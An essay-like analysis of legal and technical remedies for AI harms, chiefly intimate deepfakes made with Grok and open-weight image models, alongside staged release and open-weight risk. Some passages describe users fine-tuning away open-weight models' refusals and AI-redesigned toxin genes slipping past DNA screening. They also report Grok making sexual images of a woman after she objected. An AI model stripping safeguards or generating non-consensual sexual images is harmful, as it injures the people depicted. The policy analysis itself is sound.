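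xAI gave an idea of the results when it sued a Grok user in July 2026. It said it had made 73,604 reports that year, leading to at least 244 arrests, as The Star's *Musk's xAI sues Grok user over sexualized 'deepfakes'* (2026) reports. That is about one arrest for every 300 reports. The true rate per offender is probably higher, because several reports can concern one person and arrests can take months. But the totals themselves are uncertain. Fernández had told the Senate in April that xAI had already made more than 127,000 reports in 2026, far more than the company claimed in court three months later. Plaintiffs in another lawsuit allege that xAI failed to report adequately, including in the case of a man who used Grok to make thousands of sexual images, according to Michigan Public (2026).

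### Tracing after release

Identifying the maker cannot remove copies that other people have saved, but it can limit further harm. Police may seize the original before the maker posts it again, and they may find other pictures and victims in the account's log. When a man in Minnesota made pornography from photographs of about 80 women, police could have used a complete log to identify many of them at once, including any who did not know about the images.

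Tracing may also deter people, but only if they expect consequences once they are found. In the earlier example based on Shavell's formula, if better tracing raised the chance of a lawsuit from one in ten to one in two, the expected payment would rise from $1,000 to $5,000, still only 5 percent of the harm. Criminal penalties can add to the deterrent. In the Grok episode, many users asked for undressing pictures in public posts with their account names attached, which is a reason not to rely on traceability alone.

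Tracing is more useful when the worst harm comes some time after release, as with instructions for a weapon. A log that identifies the reader before an attack could help police prevent it. A watermark would help much less, because the text may never appear where a detector could examine it.

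## Compensation and punishment after release

Once the person who made an intimate deepfake has been identified from a log or by a witness, the victim can sue and the state can prosecute. Both remedies can be used against an offender whom no filter stopped, and they may deter others.

### What money can repair

Courts award damages to put the victim back where she was before the wrong, to deter others from doing the same, and to recognise publicly that she was wronged. Money cannot fully restore a victim once strangers have saved a nude picture of her, though it can pay for counselling, lost income and a company that searches for copies. A judge has no obvious way to price the remaining harm, because the victim never agreed to bear it for a sum of money.

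American law partly avoids the problem of measuring the loss by fixing a sum. Section 6851 of Title 15 of the U.S. Code, *Civil action relating to disclosure of intimate images*, dates from 2022 and lets people sue anyone who disclosed an intimate image of them without consent. They can claim either their actual losses or $150,000, plus legal costs. In a case before the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Alabama, a woman whose private video had allegedly reached Facebook disclaimed any actual damages and asked for the $150,000. Such an award recognises the wrong and may deter others, but it doesn't measure what she lost.

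### One victim's lawsuit

Suppose somebody posts a nude deepfake of an accountant on a forum under a made-up name. She can sue an unnamed defendant and ask the court to order the forum to disclose the account's internet address, then ask the internet provider whose address it is. If the forum keeps no records or ignores American courts, the case probably ends there. Beck reports in *Fake Images and Real Victims* that the FBI identified one man accused of posting deepfakes by matching his profile picture to driver's licence records, but the accountant cannot search those records.

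If she finds the man, she must prove that he disclosed an intimate image of her without her consent, and that he knew she had not consented or recklessly ignored the possibility. She would also have to persuade the court that the 2022 law covers deepfakes, because it defines the person depicted as someone whose body appears in the image "in whole or in part", and in a deepfake only the face may be hers. The court may let her use a pseudonym.

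According to the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), it is unsettled whether the 2022 law covers deepfakes. A court could infer that it covers only real images, because the 2025 Act has separate offences for real intimate images and "digital forgeries", and Congress left the 2022 law unchanged. But the 2025 Act also defines a forgery as a kind of "intimate visual depiction", the term used in the 2022 law, so a court could equally find that the older law covered deepfakes all along. The National Association of Attorneys General's *Congress’s Attempt to Criminalize Nonconsensual Intimate Imagery* notes that some states, such as New York, let victims sue over deepfakes under state law, however courts read the 2022 law.

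Suppose she wins $150,000 and the man owns $10,000. She can take most of what he has and perhaps part of his wages for years, since American bankruptcy law generally does not cancel debts for wilful and malicious injury. He also owes her legal costs, which he can't pay either. A lawyer paid a third of the first $10,000 would earn about $3,300 from a federal lawsuit, so few would take the case. The judge can order the man to stop showing the picture, but the order doesn't bind the people who downloaded it. She would have to find and sue each person who reposted it.

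### The DEFIANCE Act

The *DEFIANCE Act of 2025*, a bill before the U.S. Congress, would give deepfake victims a clear right to sue anyone who knowingly disclosed a deepfake of them, requested and received one, or made or possessed one intending to disclose it, if that person knew or recklessly ignored that the victim had not consented. Victims could also sue anyone who made a deepfake of them without intending to share it, if the maker knew or recklessly ignored that making it was likely to harm the victim.

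The fixed sum would stay at $150,000 unless the deepfake was connected with sexual assault, stalking or harassment, in which case it would rise to $250,000. Victims could instead claim their actual losses plus the defendant's profits. The court could also add punitive damages and order the defendant to delete the image. Victims would have ten years to sue, starting when they reasonably discovered the violation or turned 18, whichever was later.

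The bill would probably help victims most against defendants with money, such as the owner of a profitable deepfake site. According to its findings, victims "may not be able to determine who has created the content", and the bill does little to help them find out.

It also covers only images that a reasonable person could not tell from authentic ones, though labeling an image "fake" does not exempt it. A defendant could try to argue that an image is too obviously fake to be covered. In an Ohio case that Beck describes, a woman could tell that the videos she received of herself were fake, because they looked glossy and the body was not like hers. They were still humiliating enough for the sender to use them against her.

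The Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act on 13 January 2026, while Grok's undressing images were in the news. The House of Representatives has not voted on it, according to Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)* (2026). Paris Hilton returned to the Capitol on 17 November to ask for a vote, as CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote* (2026) reports. Fight for the Future's campaign page, *Pass the DEFIANCE Act!*, warns that supporters will have to start again if Congress adjourns before the House votes. An earlier version of the bill stalled in the House in 2024.

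### Prison

Prosecutors can charge a defendant who has no money to compensate the victim. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which set the 48-hour removal rule, also made it a federal crime to publish intimate images without consent or to threaten to do so. The Congressional Research Service lists the following maximum prison terms.

| Offence | Image of an adult | Image of a child |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a real image or a deepfake | 2 years | 3 years |
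| Threatening to publish a real image | 2 years | 3 years |
| Threatening to publish a deepfake | 18 months | 30 months |

For a published image of an adult, the prosecutor must prove that the defendant meant to cause harm or did cause it, and that the image is not a matter of public concern. The Act does not define "publish", so a court could decide that sending a deepfake to one person by email or private message doesn't count, although a single message to an employer may do more damage than a post that strangers see.

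James Strahler, the sender in the Ohio case, was the first person convicted under the Act. He pleaded guilty in April 2026, according to the Justice Department's *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material*. He had harassed at least six women with real and AI-generated nude pictures and sent a pornographic deepfake of one of them to her co-workers. He also made sexual images of boys from his community. 404 Media's *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* reports that a court sentenced him in September to 15 years in prison.

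Strahler's 15-year sentence is a poor guide to what a typical deepfake offender will get. He also pleaded guilty to cyberstalking and to producing obscene images of child sexual abuse, and most of the 15 years must be for those crimes, because the deepfake offence carries at most two or three. Older laws already set severe penalties where children were involved. The Justice Department's *Hilliard man sentenced to 14 years in prison* describes a man who distributed CSAM and used AI to make more of it from pictures of real children he had access to. He was sentenced for two child pornography crimes.

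Strahler's case also shows that an arrest may do little about images that already exist. Police questioned him two days after the first woman complained, and he admitted sending the images. They arrested him on a local charge, and a court order barred him from contacting her. About three months later, one of her co-workers began receiving images, including at least one he had already admitted sending. The harassment continued until around June 2025, when federal agents arrested him.

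The next two defendants are accused of posting on a larger scale. The Justice Department's *Two Individuals Arrested for Publishing AI Deepfake Pornography*, from May 2026, alleges that a New Jersey man published at least 360 albums showing about 90 women, which people viewed millions of times. A Texas man allegedly published about 113 albums showing about 50 women, including private individuals. Both are presumed innocent. Each faces up to two years in prison if convicted, which for the New Jersey man would be at most about eight days for each woman.

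Authorities have also seized whole sites. In June 2026 US authorities seized CFAKE.com and a related address, which had published hundreds of thousands of deepfakes, according to the Justice Department's *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women*. Italian police had reported the site, and French police arrested a man in Nice. The 12 sites that New York seized in September showed 1,200 people, according to Cole's *New York Seizes 12 Celebrity Deepfake Websites* (2026). In October the FBI and French authorities seized two more sites and arrested a suspected administrator, according to CyberScoop's *FBI, French authorities seize deepfake CSAM-for-sale websites* (2026). A seizure can take down thousands of pictures at once, without a removal request for each, though some visitors may move to another site.

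### Dividing one loss among thousands of people

American courts have faced the problem of copies held by people nobody can find. When a woman known as Amy was eight or nine, her uncle abused her and recorded it. At 17 she learned that thousands of unknown people had the images, according to the Federalist Society. Doyle Paroline pleaded guilty to possessing between 150 and 300 images of child abuse, two of which showed her. Amy asked him for about $3.4 million, her total losses. NCVLI's *Mixed Message From U.S. Supreme Court to Crime Victims* says these included future counselling and lost income.

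The trial court awarded Amy nothing, because prosecutors had not proved that Paroline's two images caused those losses. Her life would have been much the same if he had never downloaded them, but every other possessor could say that too, and by that reasoning she would get nothing from anyone. An appeals court instead awarded her the full amount and left Paroline to recover what he could from other offenders.

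In *Paroline v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court rejected both answers by five votes to four. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote for the majority that each possessor should pay an amount that "comports with the defendant's relative role", as quoted in the New York Times. SCOTUSblog's *Opinion analysis* explains that the amount had to be more than trivial but less than the victim's full losses, and that the Court gave trial judges no formula for setting it. Verdict's *The Supreme Court’s Approach to Restitution For Victims of Child Pornography Possession* (2014) says the majority thought full liability would punish one man for what thousands of others had done, with no practical way for him to make them contribute.

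Courthouse News reports that courts had already ordered offenders to pay Amy in at least 174 cases, in amounts from $100 to $3,543,471. She may have collected far less than the courts ordered.

Congress responded with the Amy, Vicky, and Andy Act of 2018, named after the pseudonyms of three victims. Courts still consider each offender's relative role, but anyone convicted of possessing or distributing such images must now pay each victim at least $3,000, until the victim has recovered all of her losses. At that minimum, it would take more than 1,100 convictions to cover Amy's $3.4 million. Victims can instead claim a single payment, which the Act set at $35,000, from a fund that convicted offenders pay into. That is about 1 percent of Amy's losses, but a victim can get it without seeking restitution from hundreds of offenders in court.

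Under Section 6851, each person who discloses an image may owe the full $150,000, so fifty reposters could in theory owe $7.5 million. A victim would probably collect from one or two of them at most, so a fund might serve deepfake victims better than a larger award. Companies that sell image generators could contribute to the fund, which would give victims some money even when nobody can find the person who made the image.

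### Suing the company that made the generator

In the earlier example of a $100,000 harm, an anonymous user's expected payment was $1,000. If half of all victims could successfully sue a solvent developer instead, its expected payment would be $50,000, and many of the people harmed by output its filters missed would receive compensation.

Several people have sued xAI. The writer Ashley St. Clair, who has a child with Elon Musk, filed her suit in New York in January 2026. She alleges that Grok kept producing sexual images of her after she objected, including one made from a photograph taken when she was 14, and argues that Grok is a defective product. xAI sued her in Texas, saying its terms of service required her to bring any claim there. Another woman filed a proposed class action in California the same month. xAI has also sued users, arguing that the person who types the request is responsible.

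A developer may also claim immunity under Section 230 of the Communications Act, a 1996 provision that stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. If a user uploads a deepfake to a social network, Section 230 usually protects the network from a lawsuit by the victim. Courts have not settled whether a picture generated by the developer's own model counts as information that somebody else provided.

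The argument against immunity is based on the statute's definition of a content provider, which includes anyone responsible even "in part" for creating or developing the information. When a user supplies a photograph and types "put her in a bikini", the model generates every new pixel. At a 2023 Supreme Court hearing, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI-generated text might fall outside the protection for this reason, but his remark was not a ruling. The company can argue that its model is a neutral tool, like photo-editing software, and that the user chose the victim and the purpose.

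The case for immunity may differ between outputs. A chatbot that repeats a web page word for word is close to a host. An image generator that invents a woman's naked body is much more like an author, and immunity seems hard to justify in that case.

Courts may decide some of these cases without ruling on Section 230. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother's wrongful-death suit against the chatbot company Character.AI go ahead, partly on the theory that the chatbot was a defective product. The company did not rely on Section 230, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026.

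Some officials are also pressuring the companies that distribute AI apps. In July 2026 San Francisco's city attorney sent letters demanding that Apple and Google remove 13 undressing apps from their stores, according to Beck.

### Harms too large to pay for

Even the richest developer could not pay for the damage caused by a pandemic. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, addresses this problem in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He proposes making developers of advanced AI strictly liable, so that victims would not have to prove carelessness. If a system caused a smaller accident that its developer could pay for, the court would add punitive damages for having risked a much larger disaster.

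Suppose a developer owns $10 billion and releases a model with a one in 1,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm is $1 billion. But the developer can lose only what it owns, so its expected loss is $10 million, and it has no financial reason to spend more than that on removing the risk. The other $990 million of expected harm falls on everyone else.

Suppose the same flaw also has a one in ten chance of causing a $50 million accident. To charge the developer for the missing $990 million, the court divides that amount by one tenth and adds the resulting $9.9 billion in punitive damages to the $50 million. The developer can just afford the total. Its expected payment for both events is now about $1.005 billion, which equals their expected harm, so it should take roughly as much care as a company that could pay for the catastrophe.

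Weil also proposes compulsory insurance. If this developer had to carry $100 billion of cover, the insurer's expected payout for the catastrophe would be $100 million, and it would charge at least that much. The insurer would also have reason to inspect the model and demand precautions. The cover would still leave nine tenths of the damage uncompensated, so Weil's two proposals work better together.

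The punitive award depends on a smaller accident happening before the catastrophe. If the chance of that accident were one in 1,000 instead of one in ten, the award would have to be $990 billion, which the developer could not pay. If the catastrophe came without warning, courts would have no earlier case in which to make the award. The $9.9 billion award is also 198 times the $50 million of actual damage. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. A statute that published the formula in advance might help, because part of the Court's concern is fair notice of the penalty.

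A harder objection is that a judge or jury would have to estimate the chance of something that has never happened. If they chose one in 10,000 instead of one in 1,000, the award would fall by 90%. Insurers would have the same trouble setting a premium and might refuse to cover small developers at any price. Developers also capture only part of the benefit of a useful model, so charging them for all of its risks could keep some valuable models off the market.

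These objections apply more to a precise formula than to the basic idea. A regulator deciding whether to allow a release needs the same estimates and makes the same kinds of mistakes. Weil's scheme at least gives the company, which knows the most about its own model, a reason to look for flaws before a court finds them. The scheme is better understood as prevention than as compensation, since it is meant to deter developers before a catastrophe happens.

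### Whether the threat works

In *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), a review of research on crime, the criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded that the likelihood of being caught deters people much more than the severity of the punishment. That is discouraging for deepfakes, because any one offender's risk of prosecution is probably very small. By July 2026, 14 months after the TAKE IT DOWN Act became law, Beck had found federal charges under it against three people. Experts told Michigan Public that these cases are becoming harder to prosecute (*Law enforcement is trying to combat abusive AI*, 2026). States also prosecute under their own laws, so the risk is higher than the three federal cases suggest.

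No published study seems to have measured whether the Act has reduced the number of deepfakes. Beck thinks it works against the most prolific and persistent offenders, but doubts that it will prevent isolated cases, such as a student who makes a fake nude image of one classmate. The cases so far fit this view, but they could also reflect which offenders federal prosecutors choose to pursue.

Liability has a better record outside AI. Cohen and Dehejia (2004) found that traffic deaths rose in American states that limited drivers' liability for accidents, which suggests that the threat of a lawsuit had made people more careful. Liability can also encourage useless caution. Frakes and Gruber found that American military hospitals spent about 5 percent less on patients who could not sue than on those who could, with no measurable harm to the health of those who could not. An AI developer that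 fears lawsuits could fix a dangerous filter, but it could also become needlessly cautious and refuse to answer nurses' questions.

### What a court can do that a filter cannot

The best argument for remedies after release is that they require no prediction. A filter has to estimate whether a woman agreed to a nude edit, but a court can ask her and take weeks to decide. People who use the same tool lawfully can also keep using it, including couples who agree to make pictures of each other.

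The law also applies whichever tool the offender used. Strahler had more than 24 AI platforms and over 100 web-based models on his phone. If one company had refused him, he could have tried another, and some of those services were probably built to make sexual images. Federal agents did not need all those providers to cooperate in order to arrest him. But by then he had posted more than 700 images to a website for child abuse material, and imprisoning him does not retrieve them.

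## Displacement to other sites and to models that cannot be recalled

Strahler had many AI tools, and visitors to a deepfake site often have other sites they can use when it closes. Closing one source may therefore reduce the total number of intimate deepfakes by much less than the number it supplied.

Suppose people post 1,000 new deepfakes a week on a site, and the authorities close it. If 80 percent of the deepfakes move to another site, the weekly total falls by only 200. If each one does 1.5 times as much harm on the new site, perhaps because the host ignores removal requests, closing the old site increases total harm when more than two thirds of them move.

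### The end of MrDeepfakes

In February 2018 Reddit banned r/deepfakes, a forum with over 90,000 subscribers that specialised in putting celebrities' faces on pornographic performers' bodies. According to Ding and colleagues, many members moved to a new site, MrDeepfakes, which became one of the largest places to share deepfakes and learn to make them. Its operators closed it on 5 May 2025, saying that a critical service provider had permanently withdrawn.

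A week earlier, the US House of Representatives had passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, and President Trump had indicated that he would sign it. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, treated the vote and the closure as one shock because they came too close together to separate their effects. They looked at whether people then posted fewer deepfakes on three other forums: the anonymous message board 4chan and two sites for sexual content, which they call Website A and Website B to avoid advertising them.

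A simple before-and-after count could mislead, because a whole forum can grow or shrink for reasons unrelated to deepfakes. The researchers therefore compared each deepfake section with ordinary pornographic sections of the same site. No single section was a perfect match, so they used a synthetic control, which is a weighted average of several sections. The predicted number of deepfake posts in week *t* is

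ŷₜ = w₁y₁ₜ + w₂y₂ₜ + … + wₙyₙₜ

where each *y* is the number of posts in one ordinary section that week. The weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1. Software chooses the weights that best reproduce the deepfake section's history before the shock, then keeps them fixed. As an invented example, suppose two sections have weights of 0.6 and 0.4 and receive 1,000 and 1,500 posts in a later week. The prediction is 1,200. If the deepfake section actually receives 1,900 posts, the gap is 700.

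To check whether chance could explain a gap, the researchers repeated the calculation for each ordinary section, as if the shock had affected that one instead. They then ranked the sections by how much worse the predictions became after the shock. On Website A, the deepfake section ranked first of 27, which gives a p-value of 1/27, or about 0.037.

| Section | Average weekly posts above or below the prediction | Rank | p-value |
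|---|---|---|---|
| 4chan, "Adult Requests" | +3,294 | 1st of 10 | 0.100 |
| Website A, "Fakes/AI/Deepfakes" | +737 | 1st of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | +103 | 1st of 51 | 0.020 |
| Website B, "Fakes" | +17 | 23rd of 43 | 0.535 |
| Website B, "Celebrities" | −65 | 8th of 48 | 0.167 |

The data cover 48 weeks from November 2024 to September 2025, including 23 after the shock. The gap on Website A is about half the section's average weekly posts over the study, compared with about a third on 4chan and a little over a tenth for AI-generated images on Website B. Website A also had about 111 extra newly active contributors a week, and Website B's AI section had 11. Website B's "Fakes" and "Celebrities" sections showed no significant change.

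The 4chan result is the largest but has the weakest evidence behind it. With only ten sections to compare, the p-value could not have been lower than 0.1, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. An outage had also taken 4chan offline from 14 to 25 April, just before the House vote.

Most of the 4chan posts are also requests for pictures, not pictures themselves. In a sample of 1,000 posts that opened a discussion, 86.1 percent asked for a sexual deepfake, mostly of private individuals such as girlfriends, co-workers and classmates. Many such requests may go unanswered. Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) found in *It Takes a Forum* that on another 4chan board, only 62 of 17,702 requests to make a picture got one. Their software analyzed only text and may have missed some replies. Even so, 3,294 extra posts a week could mean far fewer extra deepfakes.

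### Migration or growth

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the pressure mainly moved activity between sites, though they also see clear overall growth. Growth probably explains more of the increase than migration does. An earlier study counted 48,734 posts on MrDeepfakes, an average of only about 130 a week over its seven years, while Website A alone gained 737 a week. MrDeepfakes may have been busier than average towards the end, and its posts may not be equivalent to a forum's. The researchers also did not follow individual users between sites, so they could not tell how many had come from MrDeepfakes.

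Better AI tools would have increased the number of deepfakes with or without a new law. The synthetic control can't correct for this, because a better image generator increases the number of images in a deepfake section much more than in a section of ordinary photographs.

Other events also overlapped with the shock. Posts on Website A began to exceed the prediction in mid-March, about six weeks before the House vote and around the time of a British deadline for platforms to assess the risks of illegal content. When the researchers moved the start of the shock to that deadline, they found a similar gap of 763 posts a week. The increase looks real, but its cause is uncertain. On Website B, where users choose their own labels, some of the rise in "AI-generated" posts could come from people who would previously have labelled their posts "Celebrities".

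The study ended almost eight months before platforms had to start removing reported images, so it could not measure how well that duty works. Website A seems unlikely to comply, since it has no removal process and its records suggest it is hosted in Belize. Website B generally seems to honour removal requests, so the duty might have more effect there.

The study is good evidence that the vote and the closure did not cause a large drop in new deepfakes on these forums. This result fits some earlier cases that Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro cite. In 2018, two big sex-advertising sites closed after Congress passed laws against online sex trafficking, and within months offshore sites had more advertisements and visitors. In other research, some bans reduced activity on the platform that imposed them.

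Counting new posts also misses part of what a closure achieves. When MrDeepfakes closed, seven years of old material became harder to find. A woman whose colleague would otherwise have found her picture there may have benefited, even if the site's users posted just as much elsewhere.

### Seized addresses in 2026

In June 2026, US authorities seized CFake in what the Justice Department says was the first domain seizure under the TAKE IT DOWN Act. By some measures, CFake was far larger than MrDeepfakes. TechSpot reports that French investigators counted about 300,000 images and 7,000 videos of 14,000 people, 200,000 user accounts and 4 million monthly views.

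Seizing a domain redirects a web address to a police notice. It does not erase the files on the operator's server, so an operator with a backup can register another address. Returning is harder if the police also make an arrest, as they did in the CFake case, where they also seized cryptocurrency. In *Manhattan D.A.’s Office Seizes Domains Of 12 Illegal Websites* (2026), the Manhattan District Attorney's Office says it will keep monitoring the sites to stop them from operating under different domains.

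We can learn less about deepfakes from the October seizure. The U.S. Department of Justice's *International law enforcement operation leads to seizure of websites* (2026) describes a business that sold hacked intimate pictures and CSAM, and does not mention AI. No one appears to have published a measurement of where any of these sites' users went. Repeating the synthetic-control study around the June and September seizures would help fill that gap, especially now that the removal duty is in force.

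Users of a closed site had many alternatives in early 2026. Between 5 February and 19 March, nine months after MrDeepfakes closed, researchers found 88 sites hosting intimate deepfakes, 38 of them dedicated to them, according to Novaknown's *Cloudflare, Google and Proton Helped Keep 38 Deepfake-Abuse Sites Running* (2026). Many relied on the same few companies for services such as hosting, security certificates and email. Bot Mutiny's *Cloudflare, Google Serve Deepfake Abuse Sites* (2026) lists Cloudflare, Google, Namecheap, WordPress and Proton Mail as the dominant providers.

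This shared dependence could make displacement easier to limit. If the authorities close one of the 88 sites, its users can move to the other 87. If a company stops serving dozens of them at once, users have fewer places to go while the operators look for a replacement. Losing a single provider was enough to close MrDeepfakes. However, operators can turn to less scrupulous companies. Providers also need to know which sites to drop, and Google said it could not investigate without the specific domains.

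Users may also switch to pictures that the rules don't cover. Cole reports that images of women in public life, slightly altered to show more revealing clothes or reshaped bodies, were spreading on X in August 2026. The people who post them may be trying to avoid the rules on nudity, or may prefer such pictures.

### Thousands of models made to depict particular people

Closing sites affects where people share deepfakes but doesn't stop people from making them. Many use open-weight image generators, which they can fine-tune (train further) on a small set of pictures to depict a particular person. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) found almost 35,000 publicly downloadable variants for depicting identifiable people, most of them on Civitai, a site for sharing image models. People had downloaded these variants almost 15 million times since November 2022. Making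 a variant could take as few as 20 pictures and about 15 minutes on a consumer-grade computer.

Of the roughly 2,000 variants the researchers examined in detail, 96 percent depicted women. Some of the people depicted across the collection had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Ding and colleagues describe tens of thousands of such variants as designed for intimate deepfakes, but this count is broader because it relies mainly on Civitai's "Celebrity" tag. Many of the descriptions hinted at a sexual purpose, but others did not. The number of downloads also doesn't measure how many pictures people made, since one file can produce any number of them.

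Civitai removed models of real people in May 2025. Medeiros and colleagues saw a brief rise in mentions of deepfake tools on 4chan that July and August, which they interpret as possible displacement. This is weak evidence because their data start on 9 June, after the removal, so there is no earlier baseline for comparison. They also found guides linking to 156 files, made to depict 141 female celebrities, that people were still sharing by other means, so some copies outlasted the ban. But 156 is a tiny fraction of 35,000 files. Although people surely shared more elsewhere, the ban may have made such files much harder for casual users to find.

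Some users also seem to need help before they can make deepfakes themselves. Medeiros and colleagues identified 71 named 4chan users who started posting deepfakes after taking part in other ways. Forty of them had previously interacted with someone who taught others how to make them. Very active users may have had that contact by coincidence, but the finding fits the idea that people who lose an easy tool don't always switch to a hard one.

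### Why nobody can recall a released model

Users of an open-weight model can run it without the developer's classifiers and train away its refusals. This works because refusal training mostly affects when the model uses an ability, without removing the ability. According to *Deep Ignorance* (2025), existing protections for language models struggled to withstand more than a few dozen steps of training designed to undo them.

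Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator that Runway released in October 2022, shows how little a later withdrawal can achieve. Its training pictures came from LAION-5B, a list of links to nearly 6 billion captioned images on the web. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported 3,226 entries in LAION-5B that he suspected of leading to CSAM, and outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them. LAION, the nonprofit behind the list, withdrew it, then published a cleaned version in August 2024. People who had downloaded the original still had it, and the new list did not change models already trained on the old one.

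Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face, a large online library of AI models, that same month, but other people had copies and uploaded it again. When Hawkins and colleagues did their research, the model was getting over 3 million downloads a month there. Automated systems that fetch the same file repeatedly probably account for many of these, but the model was clearly still easy to get. Even if Hugging Face had blocked every new upload, the copies on people's own computers would have kept working.

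Withdrawing a hosted model is much more effective. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions* (2026). Customers had never had the weights, so they could not use the models until access returned on 1 July, 19 days later. If Anthropic had published the weights, the order would have had little effect on anyone who had already downloaded them.

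### What offenders use

According to the IWF's *Annual Data & Insights Report 2025* (2026), offenders immediately started using several open-source video generators that developers released in 2025. The charity's analysts found 3,443 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse that year, more than 260 times as many as in 2024. They placed 65 percent of these videos in the most severe category, compared with 43 percent of videos of real children. The charity cautions that its findings do not measure how common such material is worldwide.

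Much of this material takes effort to produce, and IWF analysts describe powerful hardware and methods that can take months to master. But the IWF also reports offenders using subscription services, nudification apps and chatbot companion sites. Members of the public had found some of these through advertisements on mainstream social media. On the 4chan board that Medeiros and colleagues studied, Grok accounted for 12.9 percent of model mentions and Stable Diffusion for 11.7 percent.

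These reports suggest that blocking at hosted services has some value even though offenders can switch to open models. A skilled and determined offender probably will switch, but someone who clicks on an advertisement out of curiosity is much less likely to spend months learning to run a video generator at home. The IWF doesn't say what share of the material came from each kind of tool, so the size of either group is unknown.

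### Removing knowledge before release

The most durable safeguard for an open-weight model may be to keep it from learning something dangerous. *Deep Ignorance* tested this by training language models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The researchers searched the training documents for suspicious terms, then used a classifier to decide which of the flagged documents to remove. They aimed to leave out knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon while keeping ordinary biology.

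The filtered models substantially resisted attempts to put that knowledge back through further training on biothreat-related text, for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens (roughly 2,000 books). This was more than ten times what models with earlier protections could withstand. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

This is a big improvement, but a filtered model could still use dangerous information from a prompt or a search tool. Filtering therefore helps most when the information is hard to find. The models were also small compared with the best ones of 2026, which might be able to work out some of the missing knowledge from what remains.

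Filtering training data is less promising for intimate deepfakes, because anyone can find nude pictures to train on. Users may also reject the filtered model. Stability AI filtered sexual images out of the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0, released in November 2022. Many users complained that the model had become worse at drawing people, and the company loosened the filter within weeks. Earlier releases can also undermine a filter, since anyone who wanted nudity could keep using version 1.5.

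### Releasing a model in stages

A developer can also delay the irreversible step while it gathers information. OpenAI published its language model GPT-2 in four increasingly large versions between February and November 2019 while watching for misuse. Today a developer could offer a model on its own servers first and publish the weights only if no serious problem appears. In the earlier worked example, a small hosted trial was better than either waiting or releasing at once, because the developer could learn about the danger and still withdraw the model.

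But a hosted trial may miss the worst risks because its users can't remove the safeguards, so the developer has to try removing them itself. Before publishing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned the larger one to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. Even that version was less capable in those areas than o3, which the company already hosted, and OpenAI judged that it added little to what other open-weight models could do. The value of such a test depends on the skill of the people doing it. Outsiders have years after release to find better methods, and the developer can't respond by changing the copies they hold.

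### The case for open weights and the marginal-risk test

The permanence that makes open weights risky is also useful. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own computers without sending patients' records to another company. Researchers can inspect the model and repeat each other's experiments on the same version. No provider can raise the price, refuse a lawful question or switch the model off. Anthropic's customers lost access to two models for 19 days in June 2026, while people running open-weight models on their own machines faced no interruption. Open weights also reduce the worry that a few companies' policies will limit what everyone can write.

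Supporters of open models say critics should measure marginal risk, which is the harm a release would add to what people can already cause with existing models, search engines and other tools. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues set out a way to assess it. An analyst describes a specific threat, establishes how serious it already is and what defences exist, and looks for evidence that the model makes it worse. The analyst also considers how easily society could defend against the added risk, and states the assumptions behind the assessment.

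Comparing a new model with what is already available is sensible because it avoids blaming the model for information already in textbooks. But the test can fail if the baseline rises with each release. Suppose developers may release any model that is no more than 5 percent more dangerous than the most dangerous one already available. After ten releases, each at the limit, the danger has grown by about 63 percent (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63), although every release passed. Also measuring each model against a fixed starting point would reveal the accumulated increase.

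A similar problem arises when several developers plan to release equally dangerous models. Each can truthfully say that its own release would add almost no risk, because the others will release theirs anyway, but together the releases may add a great deal. Regulators or the developers themselves would have to assess the releases jointly.

The result of the test depends on the harm. Another open image generator that is no better than Stable Diffusion at depicting real people probably adds little to the supply of nude pictures. The IWF's figures suggest that the first open models that could turn one photograph into a realistic video had a larger effect. For biological weapons, the result depends on whether the model repeats published knowledge or supplies a missing step. A developer that can't tell which is more likely has good reason to keep the model on its own servers until it can tell.

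## Combining defences in the deployment of frontier models

A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can put other defences behind its filters and change them after launch. How much those defences can achieve depends on which outputs get past the filters. A website can delete an intimate deepfake, but deletion cannot remove what somebody has already learned about making a biological weapon. After a cyberattack, the software's maker cannot undo the theft of data, but it can repair the flaw that the attacker used, so that the attack code no longer works on machines that have the repair.

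### What still helps after first release

| Defence | Intimate deepfake | Biological weapons advice | Cyberattack capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing the output | Deletes the copies people find | Nothing to remove | Little, since attack code can spread privately |
| Banning the account | Prevents the user's next picture | Interrupts a project that needs more answers | Can stop an attack that the model itself is running |
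| Tracing the user | Comes after the injury | May let police act before an attack | May help, unless the attacker is out of reach abroad |
| Barriers outside the AI service | Almost none | DNA-synthesis screening, control of materials, vaccines | Software patches, intrusion detection, backups |
| Compensation | Pays for some losses | Can't cover mass death | Pays for lost business, but not for lost secrecy |

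DNA-synthesis screening applies when someone needs physical material as well as knowledge. Many companies that make DNA to order first compare each order with the genetic sequences of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. This check works the same way whether the customer learned the method from a hosted chatbot, an open-weight model or a library book. But some sellers don't screen, and the software misses some dangerous sequences. In 2025, researchers led by Microsoft reported that versions of toxin genes redesigned with AI could get past the software, and that an update caught most but not all of them.

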